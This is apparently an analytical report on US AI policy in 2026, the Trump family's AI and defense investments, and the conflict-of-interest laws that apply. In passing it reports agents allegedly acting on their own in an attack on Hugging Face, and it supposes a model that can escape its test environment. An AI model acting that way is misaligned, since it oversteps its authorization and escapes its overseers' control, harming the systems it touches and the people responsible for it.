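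The third reason is Trump's own judgment. He claimed to be the only guardrail AI needs, and in the same posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He was defending government control of AI, provided that he exercises it himself, although his claim sounds like an argument for leaving companies alone. Outsiders can't check this safeguard, and it lasts only while he is in office.

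Trump also mocked the executives for requesting rules that he said could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would hurt them that badly, their warnings are more believable, because they would lose money if the government listened.

### The accord with AI companies

Two weeks later, Trump invited the same executives to the White House. On September 29 he signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Earlier that day he had again promised not to limit AI development or support guardrails, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

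The accord has four parts, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In practice, each company promises to:

- put controls on its models, including ones to stop them from hacking into other systems
- monitor its models' abilities and whether they behave as intended
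- hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work
- have a committee of its board review the internal and external reports

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Johnson called these commitments "voluntary on behalf of the industry" and Trump called them "morally binding". Nobody announced a way to enforce them. Trump expected the companies to police one another because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. The accord's text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

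Londono (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the accord was in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, although it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. An outside audit could be useful even without a legal duty, because a company's own staff may hesitate to contradict their managers, and a board committee that receives an unfavorable written report would find it hard to claim later that it did not know.

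Critics doubted that this was enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing", and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The system begins with internal controls, which makes reported lapses at OpenAI a serious problem. On the day of the meeting, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball wrote that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

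Suppose an auditor finds in March that a model due for release in April can escape from its test environment. Under the accord, the finding goes to the board committee. If the board releases the model anyway, it breaks no federal rule, and the accord gives no official the power to stop it. The company might still face legal trouble if it publicly promised audits and never carried them out, because the Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive claims. But Trump did not mention the commission when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

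The accord also involves less change than the ceremony suggested. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance used the ceremony to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

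### A new name and a task force

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the executive order Trump signed that day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government. The order has little to do with safety. Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants can keep the old one. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order cites a poll of Trump's Truth Social followers, 65 percent of whom preferred the name to "superior intelligence".

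For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in federal law. A new definition could matter more than the new name, since a narrower one could exempt some systems from laws that now cover them. The deadline fell in late November, and it is unclear whether he met it.

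On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had promoted the rare-earth loans. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

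Trump said the task force would keep the United States ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests, and consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and companies. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that he did not say what powers it would have. No later order setting them out appears to be public. Even without new authority, some members could coordinate pressure on a developer through their own agencies. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Bessent's department leads the classified testing under the June order.

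### The state laws that still apply

Developers still have duties under state law, despite the administration's efforts. At least three states have passed laws on the most powerful models, but only California's was in force in early December 2026.

| State | Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days |
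| New York | RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly outside audits. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to do something close to what the accord asks them to do voluntarily, unless Congress or a court intervenes first.

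States have also passed narrower laws on chatbots and on automated decisions about people, Duball reported. Many older laws apply to AI companies too. A class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of breaking a law against unauthorized computer access and argues that the company is responsible even if its agents acted on their own. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

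## Whether light AI regulation explains the gains

Light AI regulation explains almost none of the Pentagon money that went to the linked companies, because a law on AI developers would barely affect most of them. Light regulation matters more to the president's own shares in chipmakers and data-center suppliers. There is good evidence that technology donors and advisers influenced his AI policy, but nobody has shown that the family's holdings did.

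### The critics' argument

In a September essay republished by Truthdig, Reich attributed the president's enthusiasm for AI to his family's holdings, beginning with American Data Centers. The following week, Reich (2026) wrote that Trump is "heavily invested in the corporations pushing AI." He was responding to news that the administration was considering data-center projects on at least 17,600 acres of public land, even though, by his figure, 70 percent of Americans oppose data centers.

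The Lever's investigation, which Raw Story summarized, is about donors. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made AI companies report regularly on the advanced systems they were developing. Officials said the rule would help prevent "dangerous accidents". The Trump administration formally withdrew the proposal in December 2025. In 2025, technology executives and companies gave heavily to MAGA Inc., a super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate.

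| Date | Donor | Gift to MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Sam Altman | $5 million |
| March 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in OpenAI | $9 million |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk | $5 million |
| September 2025 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife | $25 million |

These gifts total $44 million, so the $50 million in Raw Story's headline probably includes others, such as donations to Trump's inauguration. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a tracker of industry donations, lists $42 million from AI companies and executives to Trump in the 2026 election cycle, though much of that is probably the same money.

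The strongest version of the argument is that Trump's family and its allies make more money when AI companies grow fast, that binding rules would slow those companies, and that Trump has resisted rules even when doing so hurt his party. The last part is the hardest to dismiss, because a president thinking only of votes would have kept quiet about data centers before the midterms. Instead, Trump wrote that communities that refused them would end up "backwards and poor" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump calls data center opponents 'backwards and poor'*). Voters went on to approve dozens of moratoriums on data centers, according to Lotz.

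The argument combines claims that need different evidence. The policy could make the family richer even if Trump chose it for other reasons. Officials could also have favored a linked company for reasons unrelated to AI policy.

### What a binding law would change for each company

The effect of a law depends on what it requires. A mild Utah bill from early 2026 would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported safety concerns. The Next Web (2026) reported that the bill passed a state House committee unanimously before the White House killed it. A law mandating a slowdown, which is closer to what Amodei called for in September, would be much harsher.

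Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing. Writing safety plans and hiring auditors might cost it $20 million, or 0.2 percent of its computing budget, and it would still buy as many chips as before. If a slowdown cut its computing spending by a fifth, chipmakers and data-center owners would lose $2 billion a year in sales to that developer.

| Holding or award | Effect of mandatory safety plans | Effect of a mandatory slowdown |
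|---|---|---|
| Vulcan's magnets | None | Very small |
| Unusual Machines' drone motors | None | None |
| Dell's Microsoft licenses | None | Very small |
| Hadrian's automated factories | None | Its software might improve more slowly |
| Foundation's robots, Powerus's and Anduril's drones | None, unless the law covered military use | Their software might improve more slowly |
| xAI | xAI would have to comply | Large |
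| Nvidia's and Cerebras's chips, data centers | Very small | Large |

Musk's xAI is the only company on this list that develops frontier models, so a law regulating those models would directly bind only xAI. Musk has asked for more oversight, and 1789 Capital's stake in xAI is probably tiny.

How much an AI law would affect makers of military robots and drones depends on whether it covers military systems. Legislators often exempt those systems, as the European Union did in its AI Act, and the Pentagon already has its own policy on autonomous weapons. Trump's refusal to regulate civilian developers therefore does little to protect Foundation, Powerus and Anduril, although a law that did cover military AI could subject them to expensive testing and delays.

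Dell also sells servers to data centers, so AI rules affect the value of Trump's Dell shares much more than they affect the software agreement.

A slowdown would affect data centers through their tenants. Data & Society (2026) points out that a data center is worth only as much as its tenants can reliably pay, and that lenders often hold its AI chips as collateral. If an AI company rented less computing power, the owner could lose rent at the same time as the chips securing the loan lost value.

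However, the most immediate threat to new data centers comes from local governments. The White House's proposed federal law would override many state AI rules but leave infrastructure zoning to the states, according to *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A town could still refuse a building permit even if Congress passed the proposal in full.

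Light regulation may hurt these investments. In *Trump's Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn't Even Good for AI*, Aronoff (2026) argued that the administration's permissiveness harms the companies as well as the public. If distrust of AI is driving the moratoriums, safety rules that reassured voters could make data centers more valuable. Lotz reported that Donald Trump Jr. said at the Axios conference in November that "a lot of" the opposition "is manufactured", but also that the founders of the biggest AI companies had marketed the technology badly.

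### What happened to American Data Centers

The company at the start of Reich's essay left the AI business long before he wrote about it.

Dominari Holdings launched American Data Centers with the two brothers in February 2025 and held 32 percent of it. The brothers also owned part of the company, and Eric Trump joined its board, according to Bisnow. The company planned to build AI infrastructure, but Data Center Dynamics noted that it gave no locations or specifications. Eric Trump called the venture "crucial for the development of AI infrastructure in the United States."

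About six weeks later, Hut 8, a Miami bitcoin miner that was moving into AI computing, took 80 percent of the venture. Bisnow reported that Hut 8 renamed it American Bitcoin and said the company would focus only on mining and holding bitcoin. Hut 8 transferred its mining machines to American Bitcoin and continued its shift toward AI. The machines can't run AI models because manufacturers build them to do only the calculations bitcoin requires.

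American Bitcoin's stock market debut in September 2025 briefly made the Trump brothers' stake worth more than $1.5 billion. That value came from bitcoin, and President Trump's policy on AI developers did little or nothing to create it.

1789 Capital's $1.2 billion real estate fund, whose investments Trump Jr. is to help choose, would have been a better example for Reich. Herald Economy's *AI 속도조절은 ‘안돼’라더니…트럼프 父子, 반도체·데이터센터에 거액 베팅* (2026), a Korean account of The Washington Post's September article, describes the fund as aimed at data centers. When the fund closed in August 2026, President Trump had been promoting data centers for more than a year, so it can't explain why the policy began. But it gives the family a reason to want the policy to continue. 1789 may also have raised the fund because it expected the policy to last.

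### The president's shares in AI companies

Federal disclosure forms report shares in ranges, so outsiders can't know exactly how much Trump owns. These are the main published figures for his AI-related shares other than Dell:

| Shares | Date | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | End of 2024 | $615,000 to $1.3 million |
| Apple | End of 2024 | $650,000 to $1.35 million |
| Data-center builders, suppliers and landlords | End of 2025 | Up to $25 million in total |
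| Arista Networks (networking) | 2025 | Up to $1.38 million |
| Trane (cooling) | 2025 | Nearly $1 million |
| Amphenol (connectors) | Trades in 2026 | Up to $2.78 million bought and sold |
| Nvidia | November 2026 | "Millions of dollars" |

The 2024 figures come from a Washington Post report cited in The Daily Beast. Stockton and Slade collected the supplier figures in *The Data Center Secret in Trump's Financial Disclosures*, written for the pro-labor news outlet More Perfect Union. They found that Trump had traded shares in at least 25 companies connected to data centers and put millions into Microsoft and Meta. The Post's September article also reported trades in the chipmakers Broadcom and Micron, according to Herald Economy.

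The list of suppliers is probably less deliberate than it looks. It includes the industrial gas maker Linde, the homebuilder PulteGroup and the power company Xcel Energy. These are large companies with many customers outside AI, and a fund that copies a broad stock index would own them anyway. That fits Eric Trump's defense of the account in May. Senator Warren had pointed out that it traded Nvidia shares while Jensen Huang was joining the president's trip to meet Xi Jinping. Eric Trump replied that anyone who buys an index fund such as the "Schwab 1000" gets some Nvidia, Fortune reported. Axios' *Trumpworld's presidential gold rush* (2026) quotes the Trump Organization as saying that the family receives "no advance notice of trading activity."

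Trump still has a conflict of interest, since he can read his own disclosures, but the potential stock gains are a weak motive. If he held $5 million in Nvidia and $25 million in data-center suppliers, and refusing to regulate AI raised those shares by 10 percent, he would gain $3 million on paper. His cryptocurrency ventures reportedly earned him more than $1 billion in 2025, over 300 times as much. Including Microsoft, Meta and Dell would increase the stock gain, but it would probably still be far below his cryptocurrency income.

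Some of Trump's decisions affected Nvidia far more directly than his refusal to regulate AI developers. In August 2025, his administration let Nvidia sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, an arrangement critics called an illegal tax or a bribe. Nvidia regained customers in a large market, and Trump's most recent filing at the time showed that he owned Nvidia shares.

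In November 2026 Trump helped Huang return to Nvidia. Huang had stepped down after revelations of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom the government is investigating for smuggling advanced AI chips to China, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Family’s Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026). The Times found that the president's Nvidia stake was a small part of his wealth, but that his sons were officers at firms that had invested alongside Nvidia in several technology companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that Nvidia's shares soared on the news of Huang's reinstatement. This is probably the clearest case of Trump raising the value of his own AI shares, and it involved no AI rule.

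In June, Trump also said he was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, which could hurt their shareholders, and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A president who wanted only to protect his shares would be unlikely to suggest this. But government investment can also raise a company's share price. Unusual Machines' stock, for example, rose more than 50 percent on a report of funding talks.

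### Whether donors bought the policy

Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* counted at least $764.5 million in political spending by technology executives and investors during the 2024 election cycle and most of 2025. About three-quarters favored Republicans, and Musk gave nearly half.

But the dates weaken The Lever's case. The Commerce Department's proposal would have implemented part of Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The Brockmans gave $25 million eight months later, when formally withdrawing the proposal was mostly a formality. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the order. Donations made before the platform could still have influenced that promise, and later ones could have rewarded Trump for keeping it or discouraged him from changing his mind.

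The events of September 2026 are also hard to explain if Trump was simply selling policy to donors. Altman and Musk, who are both connected to gifts on The Lever's list, had just asked for a slower pace or more oversight, and Trump rejected the idea.

There are two reasons not to take the executives' requests entirely at face value. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that Vice President Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. And The Lever found that some companies that now say they always welcomed federal regulation had campaigned against the reporting rule.

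The industry's political donors don't all want the same policy, either. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that a small group of companies and individuals had given more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the midterms. The group includes OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz, but also Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking for a slowdown.

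The best evidence of influence is that Trump canceled the signing of an AI executive order in May 2026. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) credited wealthy technology figures with changing his mind, although much of his political base favors regulation. According to heise's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*, David Sacks reportedly told him that AI companies were already cooperating and that the order would slow the United States in the race for the best AI.

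Sacks had investments in AI, so his advice raised a separate conflict of interest. But even Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a leading opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment, not the conflicts (Michigan Public, 2025). No published account of the May reversal mentions the president's sons or their companies.

### Whether the family's holdings shaped the policy

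Trump's public reasons for opposing AI rules have changed little. In July 2025 he ordered faster permits for data centers, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) cited jobs, national security and competition from other countries to justify the order. In August 2026 he told his former lawyer Michael Cohen that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot" and that data centers create "tremendous amounts of jobs and money", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026).

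Consistency is weak evidence of sincerity, since a president with a hidden motive would also choose respectable reasons and repeat them. Better evidence is that some people with nothing to gain from the family's companies reach the same conclusion. An analysis in Lawfare accepted that a 90-day government review before release would be "a real cost in a fast-moving race", and that a person could sincerely believe the security benefits were too small to justify it. It cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who pointed out that companies had released six models in one three-month period. Reviewers could easily have fallen behind at that pace. Technology companies fund many policy groups, but that funding gives the groups a different interest from a stake in Vulcan or Powerus.

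An honest official could hold the same view as Trump, so his position alone can't show whether his motive is corrupt.

The policy's changes over time are better evidence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described how the administration began to intervene in individual companies in 2026. If the family's holdings had determined the policy, the government should not have intervened while the family owned AI shares. Tech Brew attributed the reversal largely to two new models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which alarmed officials about cybersecurity. It also noted that Sacks had left in late March and that Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both seen as more concerned with security, had taken over his role. The new models and advisers explain the timing well, while no known change in the family's holdings explains it.

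The interventions also worried people who favor light regulation on principle. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". A grudge against Anthropic explains its treatment more simply than 1789's small stake in xAI, a competitor that a critic could say benefits when Anthropic is hurt. The government also took control of the launch of a model from OpenAI, another of Anthropic's rivals.

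#### Chip exports, the critics' stronger case

Decisions about chip exports reveal more about Trump's motives than the refusal to regulate developers does, because his main stated reason for opposing AI rules, beating China, can conflict with his family's financial interests when it comes to exports. Selling AI chips to China looks inconsistent with that goal, and it benefits Nvidia's shareholders. The administration argues that China will remain dependent on American technology if it keeps buying American chips. Experts disagree about whether that works, so the policy could still be sincere.

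In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a planned rule on chip exports. A former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views inside the administration on how to achieve AI supremacy.

The sale of chips to the United Arab Emirates is the critics' best example. Days before Trump's inauguration, investors tied to the Emirates bought a large stake in World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, in a deal that involved a prominent member of the country's ruling elite. A few months later, the Emirates received access to advanced American AI chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). This money is much closer to a motive than a few million dollars in Nvidia shares, because it went directly to a family business and came from a source with a clear interest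 in a particular federal decision.

The White House again denied any conflict of interest, Good Morning America reported. Freifeld wrote that the administration also made a deal to send chips to Saudi Arabia, and that both countries agreed to invest in the United States. This suggests a wider policy toward the Gulf, but the comparison is less reassuring because the Trump family also has business in Saudi Arabia.

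### Other explanations for the awards

The Pentagon had strong reasons to spend more on the kinds of products these companies sell, and those reasons did not include the AI rules for civilian developers.

The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, the first time it had given them their own budget category. About $9.4 billion of that was for aerial drones. Powerus's $82 million order, the largest it has announced, is less than 1 percent of the one-year request, and Foundation's known contracts are about 0.025 percent. With that much to spend, military buyers were bound to buy from some little-known companies.

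China's control of rare earths is a separate explanation for Vulcan's loan, since it would probably have led any administration to look for an American magnet maker to support.

The Pentagon has also wanted to buy from newer companies for years. The Obama administration opened an office in Silicon Valley for that purpose in 2015, and Trump signed an order in April 2025 telling the department to prefer commercial products and faster contracting methods. Army officials used one of these methods to hire Hadrian. The preference helps any young venture-backed company, so many of 1789's companies could have won contracts without favors. Investors also look for companies that are about to win government business, so a fund that chose well would own many future contractors even if officials never considered who the shareholders were.

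The individual companies' records partly support this. Il Foglio, summarizing the Post's investigation, noted that some of their contracts dated from the Biden administration, before the brothers invested. SpaceX and Anduril received 97 percent of the direct funding the Post found but account for only 42 percent of the future contract money. The smaller companies therefore stand to receive a much larger share in the coming years, so their awards deserve more attention than their funding so far would justify.

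These explanations show why the money was available but not why a particular company received it. The doubt is greatest for Vulcan, because Peter Navarro asked the Pentagon for the loan and officials have never explained why they preferred Vulcan to other magnet makers. The strongest evidence of influence therefore concerns magnets, which AI regulation would hardly affect. AI policy matters a great deal to the value of Trump's Nvidia shares, but they can rise without any Pentagon award. Critics who use a single explanation for both the loan and the shares make their case about Vulcan look weaker than it is.

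### What evidence would show motive

Records of how the White House made its AI decisions would be the most direct evidence. Messages or testimony about the canceled signing in May could show whether anyone mentioned the family's investments, or whether Sacks and the others talked only about China and innovation. Visitor logs and phone records could show whether the sons or 1789's partners spoke to the officials drafting AI policy. A meeting alone would prove little, but it would be much stronger evidence if a draft changed soon afterward in a way that helped one of their companies.

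Trading records could also help, because outsiders know that Trump's accounts trade constantly but not what instructions the managers received. If the managers were told to copy an index and nobody changed those instructions before major announcements, the Trump Organization's explanation would be largely correct. An instruction to buy more chip stocks shortly before a decision on exports would make the suspicion of a financial motive far more serious.

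The smaller linked companies more than tripled their government contracts and other funding deals, but nobody appears to have published a comparison with similar startups that had other investors. If those startups also more than tripled theirs, the Trump connection would seem to have made little difference overall. If they only doubled theirs, the gap would need an explanation, and researchers could check whether it appeared before or after the sons became involved. The contract records needed for this comparison are largely public.

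## What the law forbids and who can investigate

Most of what reporters have established about these awards is probably legal. The main conflict-of-interest law exempts the president and does not bind adult children who hold no office, so a president's son may own part of a company that sells to the Pentagon, and may even lobby for it. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that using political connections to advocate for a company is not against the law, and that no evidence had surfaced of either brother doing so inappropriately. The serious legal questions are about the officials who make the awards, because they face stricter rules.

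### Whom the conflict-of-interest law covers

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive branch officials from participating personally and substantially in a specific matter, such as a contract or a loan, that they know would affect their own finances. The finances of their spouse, minor children, business partners and outside employer count as their own. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the official acted willfully.

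A neighboring section excludes the president and vice president from Section 208. The usual justification is that a president can't hand his decisions to a colleague the way a contracting officer can. Section 208 also covers the financial interests of an official's minor children but not adult children, and both Trump sons are in their forties. A Pentagon official whose 17-year-old owned shares in Vulcan would have to stay out of the loan, but Section 208 would not require it if the child were 30.

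The Pentagon checks only its own employees' finances, as it told senators in March 2026. In *Following New Pentagon Response, Warren and Blumenthal Press Hegseth* (2026), published by Senator Warren's office, the two senators called the department "oblivious" to the risk from the Trump family's investments.

The gap in Section 208 for adult children also helps other officials. Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, founded Cerberus, a private equity firm that owns defense contractors. Elizabeth Warren's Senate office wrote in August that he had divested but had reserved the right to move his stake into trusts for his adult children. Section 208 would not treat the children's gains as his.

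The statute applies more directly to Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversaw the Pentagon's AI work. According to the same letter, he held between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock in July 2025, when the Pentagon offered the company a contract worth $2 million at first and up to $200 million later. He eventually sold the shares under an ethics order, at a profit of $24 million. To convict him, prosecutors would have to prove that he took part in the award, which the lawmakers did not establish.

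| Rule | President | White House and Pentagon officials | Adult sons without an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conflict-of-interest law | No | Yes | No |
| Executive branch ethics rules | No | Yes | No |
| Bribery law | Yes, but immunity limits prosecution | Yes | Yes |
| Insider-trading law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public financial disclosure | Yes | Senior officials | No |
| Foreign emoluments clause | Yes, on the usual reading | Yes | No |
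| Domestic emoluments clause | Yes | No | No |

### The laws that reach the president or his sons

Federal bribery law makes it a crime to offer an official something of value in return for an official act, and for the official to accept it. The benefit can go to someone else, so shares for a president's son could count. But prosecutors must prove the exchange. If a company gives Eric Trump shares because it hopes his name will impress the Pentagon, and no official is offered anything or agrees to anything, that is not federal bribery.

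The Supreme Court has made bribery cases harder to bring. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it held that arranging a meeting is not in itself an official act, but pressing another official for a decision can be. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it gave presidents at least presumptive immunity for official acts. Prosecutors could still charge a former president with taking a bribe, but they could not use his advisers' testimony to examine the official act itself. Justice Department policy forbids indicting a sitting president.

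The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that executive branch officials, including the president, are subject to insider-trading law and may not profit from confidential information they learn in office. Suppose an official told Trump Jr. that the Army was about to place a large order with Unusual Machines, and he bought shares before the announcement. Both could be liable if the official broke a duty by telling him and he knew about the breach.

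Democrats have cited two remarks as evidence of such trading. President Trump has said that his children "have inside information" in "almost anything they do", which Warren's office called an admission. Garcia (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, quoted Trump Jr. as saying that 1789 Capital understands the administration's aims because "we helped craft some of that messaging." Neither remark identifies a trade or any secret information, and knowing a campaign's priorities is very different from knowing about an order.

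The president must disclose his assets every year and report most stock trades within 45 days. These duties extend to his spouse and dependent children, but not to his adult sons. Investors who own more than 5 percent of a listed company must report it to securities regulators. But the sons hold most of their defense interests through funds or in private companies, which is the main reason the size of their stakes is still unknown.

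The Constitution has two clauses on "emoluments", meaning payments or profits. One bars the president from receiving emoluments beyond his salary from the federal government or the states. The other bars federal officials from accepting gifts or emoluments from foreign governments without Congress's consent. Lawyers disagree about whether either clause covers ordinary business income. On the broadest reading, the president's tiny share of Dell's Pentagon profits might count, but money that stays with his sons would not. Lawsuits during his first term didn't settle the question, because the Supreme Court ordered the last ones dismissed as moot after he left office in 2021.

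Federal purchasing rules generally stop agencies from awarding contracts to their own employees or to companies that federal employees own or control. Members of Congress face a similar ban, according to *Pocan to Introduce ELON MUSK Act to Ban Federal Government Contracts* (2025), from Congressman Mark Pocan's office. Trump's sons are neither federal employees nor members of Congress.

### A loan that a White House aide requested

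The fullest legal complaint about the Vulcan loan comes from Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group. On June 3, 2026, CREW (2026) asked the White House counsel and the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. Its complaint is about Peter Navarro and the Pentagon staff. The group acknowledged that public reporting offered no evidence that Trump Jr. or 1789 had discussed the loan with any government employee.

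CREW's best argument rests on the ethics rule against using public office for the private gain of friends. The rule comes with an example in which an official's friend has a company waiting for an export license. The official raises the delay inside the department and asks colleagues to speed up the application, which breaks the rule. Navarro's reported request looks similar, because he is a friend of Trump Jr. and staff said they had to rush. To show a violation, though, an investigator would have to establish that:

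- Navarro asked the Pentagon to help Vulcan in particular
- he knew that Trump Jr.'s firm had a stake
- he meant to benefit his friend, and was not only trying to secure a supply of magnets

Navarro has said he advocated for the package, which largely concedes the first point. He could easily have known about the stake, which Vulcan announced in August 2025, but there is no public evidence that he did. His purpose would be the hardest to prove, since he also fought for ReElement's loan. The question for the Pentagon staff is whether they gave Vulcan an advantage they denied to comparable applicants.

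Warren's office cited a different rule, under which officials should step aside when a reasonable person would question their impartiality. That rule fits Navarro less well because it lists business partners, close relatives and former employers, among others, but not friends. It does encourage officials to seek advice about any other relationship that might look improper.

CREW also cited the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 and the government's purchasing rules. That part of the complaint is weak because those laws govern purchases of goods and services, not loans.

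A proven ethics violation would lead to discipline, such as a reprimand or dismissal, not prison. In Navarro's case, the president would ultimately decide. A bribery charge would require proof that an official traded the loan for something of value. Trump Jr. promoted Navarro's book around that time, but friends often do that, and no public evidence connects the promotion to the loan.

### A contract won in open bidding

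By contrast, ten companies made offers for the July 2026 Air Force contract that went to Tandem Defense, the Powerus subsidiary. The award therefore appears to satisfy the competition law, and the sons' indirect stake does not disqualify the company. A critic would have to prove that something went wrong in the competition, for example that evaluators wrote the requirements around Tandem's drone or changed its scores, or that someone leaked rivals' prices. The procurement integrity law prohibits leaking those prices and also prohibits anyone, including a private citizen, from knowingly obtaining them.

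The evidence would be in the Air Force's evaluation file. The Air Force would struggle to explain its choice if it had announced that price would count for 40 percent of the score and Tandem then won with the sixth-lowest price and a mediocre technical rating. If Tandem had instead offered the cheapest drone that met every requirement, the sons' interest would make no legal difference.

A competition therefore leaves written scores and nine losers with a reason to complain.

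### What losing bidders, auditors and courts can do

A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The GAO normally rules within 100 days, and a prompt protest usually stops work on the contract in the meantime. Agencies don't have to follow the GAO's recommendations but nearly always do. A bidder usually has ten days to file, so the deadline for a GAO protest of the July contract has almost certainly passed.

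The other route is the Court of Federal Claims, which can block an award. Minburn is challenging Dell's eligibility there. Judges ask whether the agency followed the law and its own stated criteria. They presume that officials acted in good faith, so a bidder who alleges political favoritism needs strong evidence. A company with a simpler complaint, such as a product missing from a rival's price list, has good reason to leave politics out of its case.

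Neither route helps much with a loan. A rejected borrower could try suing under general administrative law, but the Office of Strategic Capital has wide discretion. Ordinary taxpayers usually can't sue, because courts require plaintiffs to show that they were personally harmed. The GAO also audits federal programs when Congress asks, and an audit could compare how the office treated Vulcan and the other applicants.

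Only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges, and it answers to Trump. For most federal crimes, including bribery, prosecutors have five years from the crime to bring charges. An administration taking office in January 2029 could therefore still charge a crime committed in late 2025, unless Trump had pardoned the people involved.

### The requests to the inspector general

The Pentagon's inspector general can interview staff, read internal messages and subpoena documents from companies. He can't cancel a loan or discipline anyone, and he does not oversee the White House.

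Democrats have written to him at least twice about the family. Garcia wrote alone on May 8, 2026, prompted by the Foundation and Powerus awards. He named 12 companies, including ReElement, without explaining the family's interest in it. He asked whether the department had any safeguard against appointees steering contracts to the president's relatives. CREW's complaint followed in June.

On August 4 Garcia and Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Tammy Duckworth made a broader request. They asked the inspector general to identify every Pentagon award since January 2025 to a company affiliated with the family, and to determine whether officials had broken any rules or passed confidential information to investors. They also raised the cases of Feinberg and Michael.

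ABC News quoted the August letter in October but said the lawmakers had sent it in May. The document ABC linked to carries the August date, and a release Oversight Democrats (2026) issued the next day mentions Garcia's May letter separately.

Inspector General Platte Moring does not appear to have publicly answered the August letter. Public Trust Tracker had found no response as of December 4. He could be investigating without saying so, because his office has a long-standing policy of not commenting on ongoing work, its spokeswoman told reporters in a story carried by Good Morning America.

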